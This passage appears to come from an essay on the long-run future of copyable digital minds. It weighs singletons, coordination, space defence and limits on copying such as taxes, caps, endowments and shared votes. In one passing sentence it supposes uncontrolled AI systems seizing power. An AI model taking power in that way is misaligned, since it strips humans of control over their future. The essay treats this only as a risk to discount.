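A singleton would still need to stop rivals from forming inside it, which would be hardest in space, where orders take years to arrive. Bostrom proposes that every colonist it sends out should have a basic desire to obey its fundamental laws and to pass that desire on. As technology improved, the required checks would become stricter, so that the chance of disobedience approached zero. The total risk would depend on how fast that chance fell. If the chance of a successful defection stayed at 1 per cent a century, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one within ten thousand years. If it started at 1 per cent and halved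 every century, the total risk would stay below 2 per cent forever.

### Three ways out of the competition

Assadi asks the same question about evolutionary futures in general and finds three conditions, each of which might be enough on its own to prevent one.

One way to stop the drift is a world government, which could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Countries might form one gradually by ceding power to international bodies, or one country might grow much faster than the rest and conquer them. Assadi notes that Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent during the industrial revolution. He thinks similar growth might take a country from 15 per cent, roughly where he puts China and the United States today, to something like 95 per cent. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did would have to last. If it collapsed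 after a million years, competition could still shape almost all of the future.

The second condition is strong coordination, which would let separate powers jointly prevent unwanted practices without anyone ruling them all. Assadi's example is the fishing town of Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one spot a day, so that everyone got a turn at the best places. They needed no police, because a fisher would notice if someone else was in his spot. Digital minds would find it harder to use such a system, since a mind secretly copied onto a distant computer would not take any particular individual's place and so could more easily go unnoticed.

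Larger agreements often fail because the parties can't verify each other's strength or can't trust each other's promises. Countries could make their promises more credible by depositing money they would lose if they broke their word, or by jointly building robots to enforce the terms. But joint engineering offers chances to cheat. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking software for checking nuclear disarmament that would secretly help one side. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could have pretended to dismantle weapons it was keeping. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve the trust problem by showing one another their code. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident, because such systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains.

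The third condition is a strong defensive advantage, which would let a community ignore its competitors because they couldn't take anything from it. Farmers displaced most foragers, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. The Andaman Islanders may have kept their way of life for this reason.

Bostrom and Assadi disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom's definition of a singleton covers a stable alliance and even a shared moral code, so an agreement strong enough to stop the drift would probably count as one. They do disagree about whether a slower-growing community can defend itself. Bostrom assumes that it will eventually lose to its rivals, while Assadi allows that good enough defences might save it.

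### Multiplying the odds

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

He gives no figures of his own. Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts the three probabilities at 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Their product is 0.144, so this person should think the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 14 per cent.

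The 14 per cent probability is a lower bound because a protection may exist and still fail. A world government might be incompetent, or might approve of what competition produces. If protections failed in a quarter of the cases where they existed, the probability would rise to about 36 per cent.

The calculation is most useful against people who dismiss the possibility. If the three probabilities are equal, each must be under about 0.22 to bring the bound below 1 per cent, so a person would need to be at least 78 per cent confident in each protection. The calculation is also easy to misuse, because the later probabilities apply only to worlds where the earlier protections have failed. A world too divided to form a government may also be bad at keeping treaties and quick to build weapons. If that raised the last two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.6, the bound would double to 29 per cent.

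Assadi would reduce the figure to allow for the chance that humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI systems seize power first. In the Hear This Idea interview he calls the multiplication "kind of goofy" and says that anyone doing it should specify that the evolutionary future is irreversible. If all three protections are missing, nobody can choose where competition leads, but it might by luck lead somewhere people would have chosen. The bound therefore measures the chance that nobody controls the future. It doesn't show whether that future would be bad or whether anyone should try to prevent it.

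### Would defence beat attack in space?

The third figure depends on physics and engineering that nobody yet understands well. Those who expect defenders to win point out that an attacker crossing empty space is visible from far away. The expansion of the universe will also help defenders, because it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another within tens of billions of years.

Gwern Branwen argues the opposite in the essay Colder Wars, which Assadi discusses on Hear This Idea. A projectile can reach enormous speeds in space and arrive from any direction. By my calculation, a one-tonne object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries as much energy as about 100 million tonnes of TNT, roughly twice the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. The victim may also be unable to tell who fired it. The threat of retaliation would then deter nobody, and each side would have reason to strike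 first. Assadi takes no firm view, and neither argument seems strong enough to justify one.

Strong defences wouldn't necessarily stop selection either. Assadi and his host imagine a universe in which whoever reaches a star keeps it forever and nobody fights. The people most obsessed with reaching stars could still end up with most of them. Defences would help only if they came early, or if obsession made little difference to how much anyone could claim. They would also do nothing about selection inside each territory.

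Some defences would themselves be frightening. Assadi imagines that every state has a bomb able to destroy the world, so no state dares to interfere with another. Each community could then live as it liked, as long as nobody ever set off a bomb.

### Rot, and the long reflection

Hanson worries that civilization would rot under a civilization-wide government while "clinging on to its legacy values". In the Overcoming Bias post on evolved values, he adds that stopping evolution would work only until the civilization met aliens who had kept competing. Assadi leaves this problem out of his analysis, but notes that it would recur whenever civilizations met.

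The argument that a world government would rot rests on an analogy. Assadi reports Hanson's observation that living bodies, software, companies and legal systems all tend to decay with age. New companies replace failing ones, but nothing would replace a failing world government. This is a good reason to worry, but the comparison is loose. A singleton could let companies, cities and schools compete and fail, as national governments do now, so it would be at risk mainly in the parts that nothing can replace. Rot could even end the singleton's control over evolution, since a government too decayed to collect taxes would be unable to enforce it. Competition would then resume after a long period of decline.

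Others would stop competition only for a while. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and then spend perhaps centuries deciding what kind of future it wants. Hanson objected in 2021 that ordinary choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that are impractical to reverse. Avoiding irreversible change for centuries would therefore require strict control over ordinary life, even if the only aim were to reflect.

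This objection is stronger for digital minds than for people. An em population could copy itself fifty times over in a year, so even a ten-year pause would let selection transform it unless someone controlled copying throughout. But a long reflection can allow change as long as people can still choose among the most important options at the end. How much control this would take depends on which options they insist on keeping.

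### Getting a worse controller than you wanted

Even a singleton that never decayed might be run by the wrong people. Carlsmith observes that supporters of central control tend to picture their favourite version and then get a different one. Besides tyranny, he lists stagnation, incompetence and a uniform culture as risks. He compares such a regime to guilds and monopolies, which keep newcomers out and so face no pressure to improve, and its ruler to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him.

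Whether a singleton is worth creating depends heavily on who would control it. As a rough illustration, suppose someone values a good singleton at 100, open competition at 40 and a permanent tyranny at minus 100, and thinks any singleton would be either good or tyrannical. Creating one is worth the risk only if the chance of a good one is above 70 per cent. For someone who expected nothing of value to survive competition, and so valued it at zero, the chance would only have to be above 50 per cent. So people who agree about the dangers of a world government can still disagree about whether to create one.

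A tyranny without rivals might also last much longer than past ones. Assadi quotes an essay by Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its subjects and rulers would have no better country to compare it with. Stagnation might even protect it, because forbidding all change is easier than working out which changes are dangerous.

In ForeCast's *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith describes pessimists who think that selection happens wherever things vary, among ideas and habits as well as armies. They think a government would need "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", with control at every scale of life, to stop all of it. He replies that a government may need to limit only a few kinds of competition, as market economies already do when they forbid violence. It is hard to know in advance which kinds matter.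 For example, a rule that limited copying would not stop a fashion for overwork from spreading from mind to mind.

Assadi doubts that deliberate efforts would achieve much. If competition has shaped history more than decisions have, we should expect a decision to stop it to have little effect too. This argument is a reason to lower our hopes, but it isn't conclusive, because no earlier generation could inspect minds or store its goals in software.

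### What each measure takes away

The measures differ a good deal in which of the four freedoms they remove.

| Measure | Copying oneself | Changing one's values | Refusing work or leaving | Living by values that don't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unplanned change | Exact copies only | Lost | No place to go without the ban | Kept only for values the founders had |
| Steering taxes and subsidies | Kept, but dearer for taxed types | Kept, but sometimes costly | May refuse work, but can't escape the tax | Easier for approved ways of life |
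| Ban on dangerous types | Lost for those types | Lost where it would create such a type | Mostly kept | Mostly kept |
| Built-in desire to obey | Kept if copies share the desire | Lost as far as the basic laws go | May move, but the law goes too | Depends on the laws |
| Treaty between separate powers | Limited where the treaty applies | Limited where the treaty applies | May move if another power admits them | Depends on where they live |
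| Strong local defences | Local rulers decide | Local rulers decide | Local rulers decide | Local rulers decide |

Steering taxes are by far the mildest measure on the list that could work by itself, and they support the freedom that poverty threatens most. But every measure that has to apply everywhere limits the freedom to leave. If ems could move to a place without the tax, selection would continue there, and its inhabitants would eventually outgrow everyone else. A singleton could let people move between very different communities, but not beyond its reach. For an em who hates her government, this might be the greatest loss.

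Strong defences remove the need for a universal authority, but they may leave an individual worse off than a singleton would, because the defences that keep competitors out would also stop anyone from rescuing her if the local ruler enslaved her. Defenders of openness who hope that strong defences will make world government unnecessary should therefore ask who will control each territory.

### Could an authority have great power and rarely use it?

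Bostrom replies that a singleton could be a minimal structure that hardly disturbs its inhabitants. It could allow novelty and experimentation, even by minds with no interest in eudaemonic pursuits, because it could step in later if something went wrong.

A simple calculation of how fast selection works gives this reply some support. If workers start at 1 per cent of the population, copy weekly and have a 1 per cent advantage, a singleton that acts only when they reach 10 per cent would have more than four and a half years to watch and discuss. With a 10 per cent advantage, it would still have about six months. With that much warning, it needn't approve each experiment in advance.

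To stop the drift, a singleton would have to know how many workers there were, including hidden copies. It would also have to tell minds that love only work from minds that are merely busy, perhaps by reading them. Bostrom expects better surveillance and lie detection to make a singleton easier to establish. The same tools would take away much of its citizens' privacy, even if it never punished anyone.

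Philosophers also disagree about whether unused power reduces freedom. Berlin measured freedom by the options open to a person, so on his view a ruler who leaves them all open takes no freedom away. In Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if the interference never happens, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On Pettit's view, a minimal singleton would leave its citizens free only if they controlled it, for instance through courts and elections that it couldn't abolish. A democratic world republic could meet that condition, but a benevolent superintelligent machine, which Bostrom also counts as a possible singleton, probably could not.

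Carlsmith also points out in his talk that a civilization may need similar powers anyway, to stop people from creating minds that enjoy cruelty or from spreading recipes for weapons that could destroy everything. If so, stopping drift would reduce freedom only by the extra control it required. This argument helps only if the same powers would serve both purposes. Monitoring for dangerous weapons, for example, wouldn't reveal which lawyers had lost their love of music.

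### Could values stay fixed without police?

If minds kept their values unaided, nobody would need to watch them. This might happen if AI systems stored their goals with error correction, as Assadi describes, or if people could extend their lives indefinitely. Assadi notes that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. If leaders stopped ageing, they could stay in charge indefinitely.

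But someone must also act on stored values. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi remarks that there are still many Bibles, though it isn't clear that anyone is putting the Bible's values into practice. In the ForeCast interview, Carlsmith says many writers about the future assume that a civilization could sign commitments stable enough to withstand whatever happens next, which he calls a substantial empirical assumption. The assumption is especially doubtful if people sign the commitments before technology has reached its limits, because a later invention may defeat them.

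Recent writers on lock-in are more confident that arrangements could last. *Here Are The Pathways*, by the founder of Formation Research, uses "lock-in" for any feature of the world, typically a harmful one, that stays stable for centuries or longer. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) starts from the common objection that the effects of present actions, other than those that prevent extinction, will eventually "wash out". Forethought's wider series, *Better Futures*, argues instead that lasting effects are likely, and soon.

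Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever holds them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade or give away some of them, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Rulers with better forecasts would also be less likely to lose power by mistake. According to *How to Make the Future Better*, a country or company might outgrow everyone else without a war by claiming the solar system's unowned resources, which could give it a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight.

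Assadi treats strong defence as a way for communities to escape competition and choose their own futures. Forethought's scenario has the same physics, but most communities may arrive too late to hold any territory. The race to claim it would then determine who gets to choose their future, and would probably favour whoever cared most about winning.

Minds that never change their values would have lost one of the four freedoms, and might not notice. A lawyer who fixes her own values with a safety pact has used that freedom, like someone who makes a binding promise, but a founder who fixes the values of every later mind has used it on their behalf. This would leave later minds no way to correct the founder's mistakes, though it might look like the gentlest way to stop drift because it needs no police or punishment. Carlsmith says in the ForeCast interview that present morality is incoherent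 and needs much more progress, which people couldn't make after a lock-in. He wants to limit some kinds of competition and leave others running, because people have relied on bottom-up competition to learn.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends keeping options open, above all by preventing autocracy, and the series also considers explicitly temporary commitments. A temporary steering tax would let people test whether it protected theatre-lovers without binding their descendants to it. It would also need someone strong enough to enforce it and willing to give up that power on the agreed date. Once the tax ended, the workers would immediately start to gain again.

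## Would limits on copying protect freedom or take it away?

A steering tax works only if officials can tell a theatre-lover from a worker. A limit on copying looks simpler because officials would only have to count copies. It also addresses the cause of the poverty, since wages fall to running costs only if people can keep making copies. But it openly takes away one of the four freedoms, and the best-known argument for doing that is about human births.

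### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) describes a pasture open to everyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten herders share it, and that an extra cow earns her owner 1 but does 1.5 worth of damage to the grass. The owner bears only a tenth of the damage, so he gains 0.85 by adding the cow while the village as a whole loses 0.5. Every herder has the same reason to add cows, so they keep doing it until the grass is gone. Hardin thought births worked like this wherever a welfare state looked after every child, because the parents of a large family passed most of the cost to other people. He thought appeals to conscience would make things worse, since people who responded would have fewer children and so pass on their conscience to fewer people.

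Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". He compared it to the law against robbing banks, and to parking meters, which let people park for as long as they like but make a long stay expensive. He admitted that such arrangements might be unjust, but thought injustice was better than ruin.

The lawyer's copies fit this picture less well than they seem to. A copy who earns her running costs takes nothing from a common store. She lowers other lawyers' wages, but their clients save what the lawyers lose. Hardin accepted that if families bore the whole cost of their children, the public would have no reason to limit family size. His argument therefore applies to ems only where they share something, such as a guaranteed income (which unlimited copying would bankrupt), unclaimed stars, or votes. Where every copy covers her own costs, the case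 for a limit has to rest mainly on how little freedom the copies have.

### Herders who made their own rules

Hardin saw two ways to save a pasture, private ownership and government control. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Elinor Ostrom, Burger and colleagues replied that he had overlooked the herders, who often make and enforce their own rules. They concluded that tragedies of the commons are "real, but not inevitable".

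One example is the grassland that stretches across Mongolia, northern China and southern Siberia. Russia and China settled their herders on state collectives, and China later divided the pasture among households. Mongolia let its herders keep moving between seasonal pastures that groups held in common. About three-quarters of the Russian grassland has deteriorated, compared with more than a third of the Chinese and a tenth of the Mongolian. In Nepal, the government replaced five irrigation systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees with a single modern one, which has never reliably supplied more than two of the villages.

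In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reported experiments showing that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a shared resource, and that letting them talk to one another reduces this overuse.

This is good news for anyone who wants limits without a singleton, but the evidence comes from herders and farmers, who, unlike digital minds, can't copy themselves in minutes. *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) lists five conditions that make such arrangements easier, and copying makes all of them harder to meet.

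Monitoring should be easy. Trees are easier to watch than fish, and a hidden copy is harder to watch than either, although inspectors might do better by counting large computers and their power supplies. Population and technology should change at a moderate pace, and a population that doubles every week grows too fast. Users should meet often and know one another. Members of a clan would, but ems who run at very different speeds could hardly hold a conversation. It should be easy to keep outsiders out, which is difficult when a mind can arrive as a file. Finally, users should support the rules. Selection directly weakens that support, because minds who dislike a limit on copying and find ways around it leave more copies than minds who respect it.

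Ostrom and her colleagues describe a mild form of the same problem among people. When newcomers arrive quickly and don't share the local rules, the original users may give up their own restraint and join the race. A group can sustain cooperation if it starts with few purely selfish members. A society of ems might start with few but soon have many.

### What governments did to parents

Governments have tried Hardin's remedy on humans, and much of that record is shameful. Indira Gandhi's government, ruling India under emergency powers, sterilized about eight million people in 1976 and 1977, and officials threatened many of them with the loss of pay, housing or permits. In China, officials enforcing the one-child policy of 1980 to 2015 forced women to have abortions and sterilizations. Many families hid their extra children, who grew up without the papers they needed for school or medical care.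 China's birth rate had already fallen by about half in the 1970s, though under an earlier campaign that also used pressure.

A defender of Hardin can say that neither government met his condition, since the people they coerced had not agreed to it. Indian voters removed their government as soon as they had the chance, in March 1977. But the condition is hard to meet, because a majority can agree to coerce a minority, and the burden tends to fall on people with little power.

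Some of this horror would not carry over to digital minds. Enforcing a limit on copying needs no surgery, and an em whom the law stops from copying herself loses much less than a woman whom officials have sterilized. But the problem of the hidden child would carry over. An illegal copy is a person as soon as she starts to run. If the authorities delete her, they kill someone for another person's offence, and if they let her live as others do, the law has no force. Slowing her down would be less cruel and would cut her running costs in proportion, but it would still punish her for something she didn't do. A decent law would fine whoever made the copy and use the money to support her, though this would work badly against makers who had nothing to seize.

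### A tax on copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that if voters forced politicians to act, they should tax uploads and their copies instead of forbidding them, and give the proceeds to whoever would otherwise lose out. Total wealth, he argued, would still grow faster than without uploads. He opposed delay partly because hardware would keep getting cheaper. The first uploads could then run very fast and copy themselves cheaply, so copies of a few dozen people might take nearly every job. He opposed segregation because violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups that mix, such as short and tall people, who are often friends.

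A tax on copies could reduce their number without making any of them freer. Suppose a government charges 50 a month for each running copy. The lawyer's rivals would then stop copying themselves when the wage fell to 150 instead of 100. She would earn 150, pay 98 in running costs and 50 in tax, and have 2 left, the same as before the tax.

Returning the money to every em equally doesn't help either. Each new copy would get back the 50 she paid, so copying would resume until the wage was 100 again. The money makes people freer only if it goes to a group that copying can't enlarge, such as humans or minds alive on a certain date. Hanson wrote in a footnote that, counted per copy, his tax would therefore fall on the poor and benefit the relatively rich. A government could partly avoid this by spending the money on things that cost about the same for a thousand users as for a million, such as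 courts and libraries.

A one-time fee for each copy would work differently. If the fee were 10, a lawyer who lived for ten years of her own time could pay it off at about 0.08 a month, but a spur who worked for one hour would earn only about 0.28 and could never pay it. The fee would prevent most one-hour lives and barely affect longer ones, so anyone who doubts that spurs can consent to their own endings has a reason to favor it. Clients would pay more, because long-lived workers need hardware while they rest. Either form of the tax would leave people formally free to copy themselves, and inspectors would need to know only how many copies exist and who made them.

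### A cap on numbers

Shulman and Bostrom mention permits that a government would hand out by quota. If a quota halved the number of contract lawyers to half a million and so doubled their pay to 200 a month, the extra 100 would go to whoever owned the permits. A lawyer who owned hers for life and couldn't sell it would gain about six free hours a day. If lawyers could sell their permits, investors would buy them up and lease them back for as much as the lawyers could pay, about 100 a month, and each lawyer would again have 2 left.

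Governments usually make permits tradable because trade puts them to their most productive use. Dietz and colleagues report that tradable allowances worked well against sulphur dioxide and lead in the United States. They also warn that established users tend to have too much influence over the first allocation. Among ems, the established users would be the earliest clans, and a mind made later could get a permit only by buying one from them.

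The best schemes also had clearly defined permits, but "one mind" is hard to define. Half a million lawyers who doubled their speed would do the work of a million, and their pay for each month they experienced would fall back to about 100. Each lawyer would profit from speeding up as long as the others didn't, so the cap would recreate the problem of Hardin's pasture among the people it was meant to protect. Larger minds would have the same effect. An effective cap would have to limit the total computing that minds use, so officials would control how fast and how widely people think, as well as how often they copy themselves.

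A cap can also put existing minds in danger. Shulman and Bostrom note that a deleted digital mind can be replaced at once by a copy of the newest edition, so employers will be tempted to erase workers who fall behind. A cap strengthens this temptation by making each place under it scarcer and more valuable. Lifetime permits that belong to the minds themselves would remove the temptation, but if no mind ever died, no places would open up for new ones.

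### An endowment for every copy

Another of Shulman and Bostrom's suggestions is that prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs. A stronger version would give the money to the copy herself. Consider minds that run at human speed in an ordinary economy where capital returns 5 per cent a year. To live without working, a copy needs:

endowment = yearly running costs ÷ yearly return

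At a 5 per cent return, the endowment comes to twenty years of running costs, or 23,520 for a lawyer who pays 98 a month. The number of minds can then grow only as fast as the capital available for endowments. If that capital is worth twenty million years of one mind's running costs, it supports a million minds, and supporting a second million would require twice as much.

An endowed lawyer who lives on her returns can save her whole wage of 100 a month and, with interest, endow a copy after 14 years. In Hanson's em economy, where wealth doubles every month, an endowment would need to cover only about six weeks of running costs, and the population could double monthly. That is still much slower than doubling every week, and no faster than the economy grows.

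Of the four rules, this one does the most for effective freedom. A copy can turn down any client, leave any firm and spend her life on music. The losers are lenders, minds who want copies but can't afford them, and the copies who never get made. The rule is harder on poor minds than on rich ones. A lawyer who was made before it took effect and still saves 2 a month would need about 80 years, with interest, to endow a single copy.

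It also depends on returns not falling. The table shows what happens to a lawyer whose twenty-year endowment suddenly earns less, assuming she can still earn 100 a month by working twelve hours a day.

| Yearly return | Share of her costs it covers | Work needed to cover the rest | Years until it runs out if she won't work | Endowment a new copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | None | Never | 20 years of costs |
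| 4% | 80% | 2.4 hours a day | 41 | 25 years |
| 3% | 60% | 4.7 hours a day | 31 | 33 years |
| 2% | 40% | 7.1 hours a day | 26 | 50 years |
| 1% | 20% | 9.4 hours a day | 22 | 100 years |

How a lower return affects her depends on why it falls as well as how far. The rule itself would push returns down over time, because it lets machines accumulate while minds stay scarce. But scarce minds earn more, so she would need to work less than the table shows. If returns fall because the whole economy has stopped growing, wages may not rise to help her. Her costs could also go up, for instance if a crowded society bid up the price of energy. Owning a computer with its own power supply would protect her better than money would.

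Someone would have to check that endowments were real, since a clan might show inspectors the same 23,520 for each of a hundred copies. A copy might gamble hers away or pledge it as security for a loan, so the law would have to stop her from selling it, which limits her freedom to use it. The most likely loophole is a contract that makes a copy sign over her future wages to an investor as a condition of existing. Copying for profit would then continue, and she would again be working to pay off a debt.

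Without that loophole, hardly anyone would make copies for profit, since a lawyer with an endowment could stop work on her first day. Most copies would be made by minds who wanted descendants enough to pay for them. Selection would then spread the wish for descendants, which Hanson, in his post on evolved values, expects to happen in the long run anyway. Suppose 1 per cent of the lawyers save all their wages for endowments, while the theatre-lovers spend theirs on plays and make no copies. The savers double every 14 years and make up half the population after about 93. The theatre-lovers are no poorer and have as much free time as before. But if every mind has a vote, the savers can now vote to reduce the endowment, and they have a strong reason to.

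### One mind, how many votes?

Shulman and Bostrom foresaw trouble in a society that combines free copying with democracy. They argue that if humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, they would surely restrict births. They also argue that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they would change the constitution so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most clones. Their test for a rule about digital minds is whether we would accept it for humans with the same powers.

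One change they suggest is that anyone who makes copies must share one vote with those copies. This would protect the endowment rule from the savers, who after 93 years would be half the population but have only 1 per cent of the votes, so they couldn't repeal it. By then, though, each saver would have about a hundredth of a vote because of choices her ancestors made, even though she is as much a person as any theatre-lover and has to obey the same laws. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* lists principles for lasting commons that Ostrom and others have drawn from case studies. One is that most of the people affected by the rules should be able to take part in changing them. If copies of copies keep sharing one vote, most of the people subject to the endowment rule will eventually have almost no say in it.

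Shulman and Bostrom also consider filling the world with a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold its institutions. They acknowledge that designing someone to consent may be wrong, but offer the defence that a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, whereas a child has natural ones that parents can leave alone. That defence doesn't cover ems, whose default is the character of the person scanned. The proposal is also a plan for controlling values, so they evidently doubted that limits on reproduction would be enough.

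### A ban on locusts only

A member of Carlsmith's audience made a much narrower proposal. If only locust-like minds make competition hopeless, people could agree to allow every kind of value except theirs. Carlsmith added minds that enjoy cruelty to the ban, though he treated them as a separate problem. He agreed that the fewer kinds of mind a society had to prevent, the better, but said it would first have to go through every other way good values might be at a disadvantage.

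On paper, this ban takes a freedom only from would-be locusts and their makers, and everyone else keeps all four. But inspectors can't enforce it by counting copies. They have to find out what each mind wants, so the rule that removes the fewest freedoms requires the most intrusive monitoring. Officials could also use the label against people they dislike, and an ambitious clan might look very much like a locust to its competitors.

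Another questioner pointed out that no full locusts exist, and that the first to appear will be half-locusts. Carlsmith replied that the same remedies would apply, but to a gradient. That makes a ban hard to write, because a ban needs a cutoff. Suppose the law forbids any mind that would put more than 90 per cent of its spare income into growth. Selection would still favour minds at 90 per cent over a mind that loves theatre and puts in half, and the population would gather just under the limit. Such minds could also arise without anyone creating them on purpose. A lawyer who works for centuries to pay for her retirement may come to love the work, and a ban on creating locusts would not cover her.

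The ban could still be worth having. A mind that keeps even a tenth of its income for something besides growth has something to lose in a wasteful race, so others can bargain with it. That would make treaties easier to agree on, but it would do nothing about poverty, because a world without minds that spend everything on growth could still consist almost entirely of lawyers with 2 a month to spare.

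### The country next door

Hanson expected that if one country forbade uploads, another would develop them. The same reasoning applies to limits on copying. The four rules fail in different ways.

The cap and the tax are the most vulnerable to foreign competition. A country whose capped lawyers charge 200 a month will lose its clients to a country whose lawyers charge 100, even if nobody invades. To keep wages up, the government would have to keep out foreign work as well as foreign workers. The endowment survives this competition better, because the lawyer doesn't live on her wages. She might even gain from the neighbour, since capital should earn good returns in a place where workers are cheap and plentiful. But like Hanson's retiree, she would then depend on minds with different values to keep respecting her property.

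An em who wants a thousand copies could also move abroad and make them there. The country with the limit could respect her freedom to leave, as long as it didn't have to let all the copies return. Keeping a thousand versions of a citizen from going home would be deeply inhumane, but if the country let them all in, ems could evade the limit by copying themselves abroad.

In the longer run, a country that allows free copying may grow faster than one that limits it, and the limiting country would then need strong defences, a singleton on its side, or a treaty. Dietz and colleagues contrast the 1987 Montreal Protocol, after which concentrations of ozone-destroying chemicals stopped rising, with efforts to limit greenhouse gases, which had made no difference by 2003. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, while almost everyone burns fuel. Copying is like burning fuel, because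 any mind could do it. But if only a few factories could make the hardware, a treaty among their governments might hold for as long as that stayed true. The limiting country's rivals could also include aliens, though Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that we won't meet any.

A deal might be possible between people who want limits on copying and people who want as many digital minds as possible. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving every resource to digital minds with giving them 99.99 per cent and humans the rest. For someone who counts total welfare, the second is almost as good as the first, and the humans would still be immensely rich. A region with endowments and limits on copying could likewise take up a tiny part of the world's resources, and people who want as many minds as possible would lose almost nothing by leaving it alone. But they would have to keep the bargain long after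 selection had changed them.

### Where selection goes next

Some participants in the discussion of *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* doubted that any limit could last. One wrote that if being responsible keeps families small, people will evolve to be irresponsible. Another answered that our bodies manage to limit cell numbers, since most cells stop dividing when they receive signals to stop, and the immune system kills most of those that don't. A society might manage it too, they suggested, if it added controls faster than its members found ways around them. But the comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, which amounts to controlling their values as well as their numbers, and no cell is free to leave.

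If a society limits the number of minds but not their values, selection continues on whatever the limit doesn't cover. A cap on numbers favours fast and large minds, and tradable permits favour those who give up the most to buy one. Endowment requirements favour those who save hardest to have descendants. If officials hand out places, minds who are good at pleasing officials will get them. So a limit on copying isn't a stable way to preserve a civilization's values, although it can make them change over centuries rather than years.

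Limits on copying can protect freedom, at least when they take the form of an endowment. Theatre-lovers who are becoming a minority can still go to the theatre, which they can't do in an open market on 2 a month. They keep this freedom only while the rule lasts. Shared votes and a guarded border would help to preserve the rule, but both would take some freedom from later copies. The rule also can't stop a fashion for overwork from spreading by persuasion. But a mind with an endowment can listen to the argument for working harder and refuse. If she is persuaded, she has at least changed her own values, which is one of the four freedoms.
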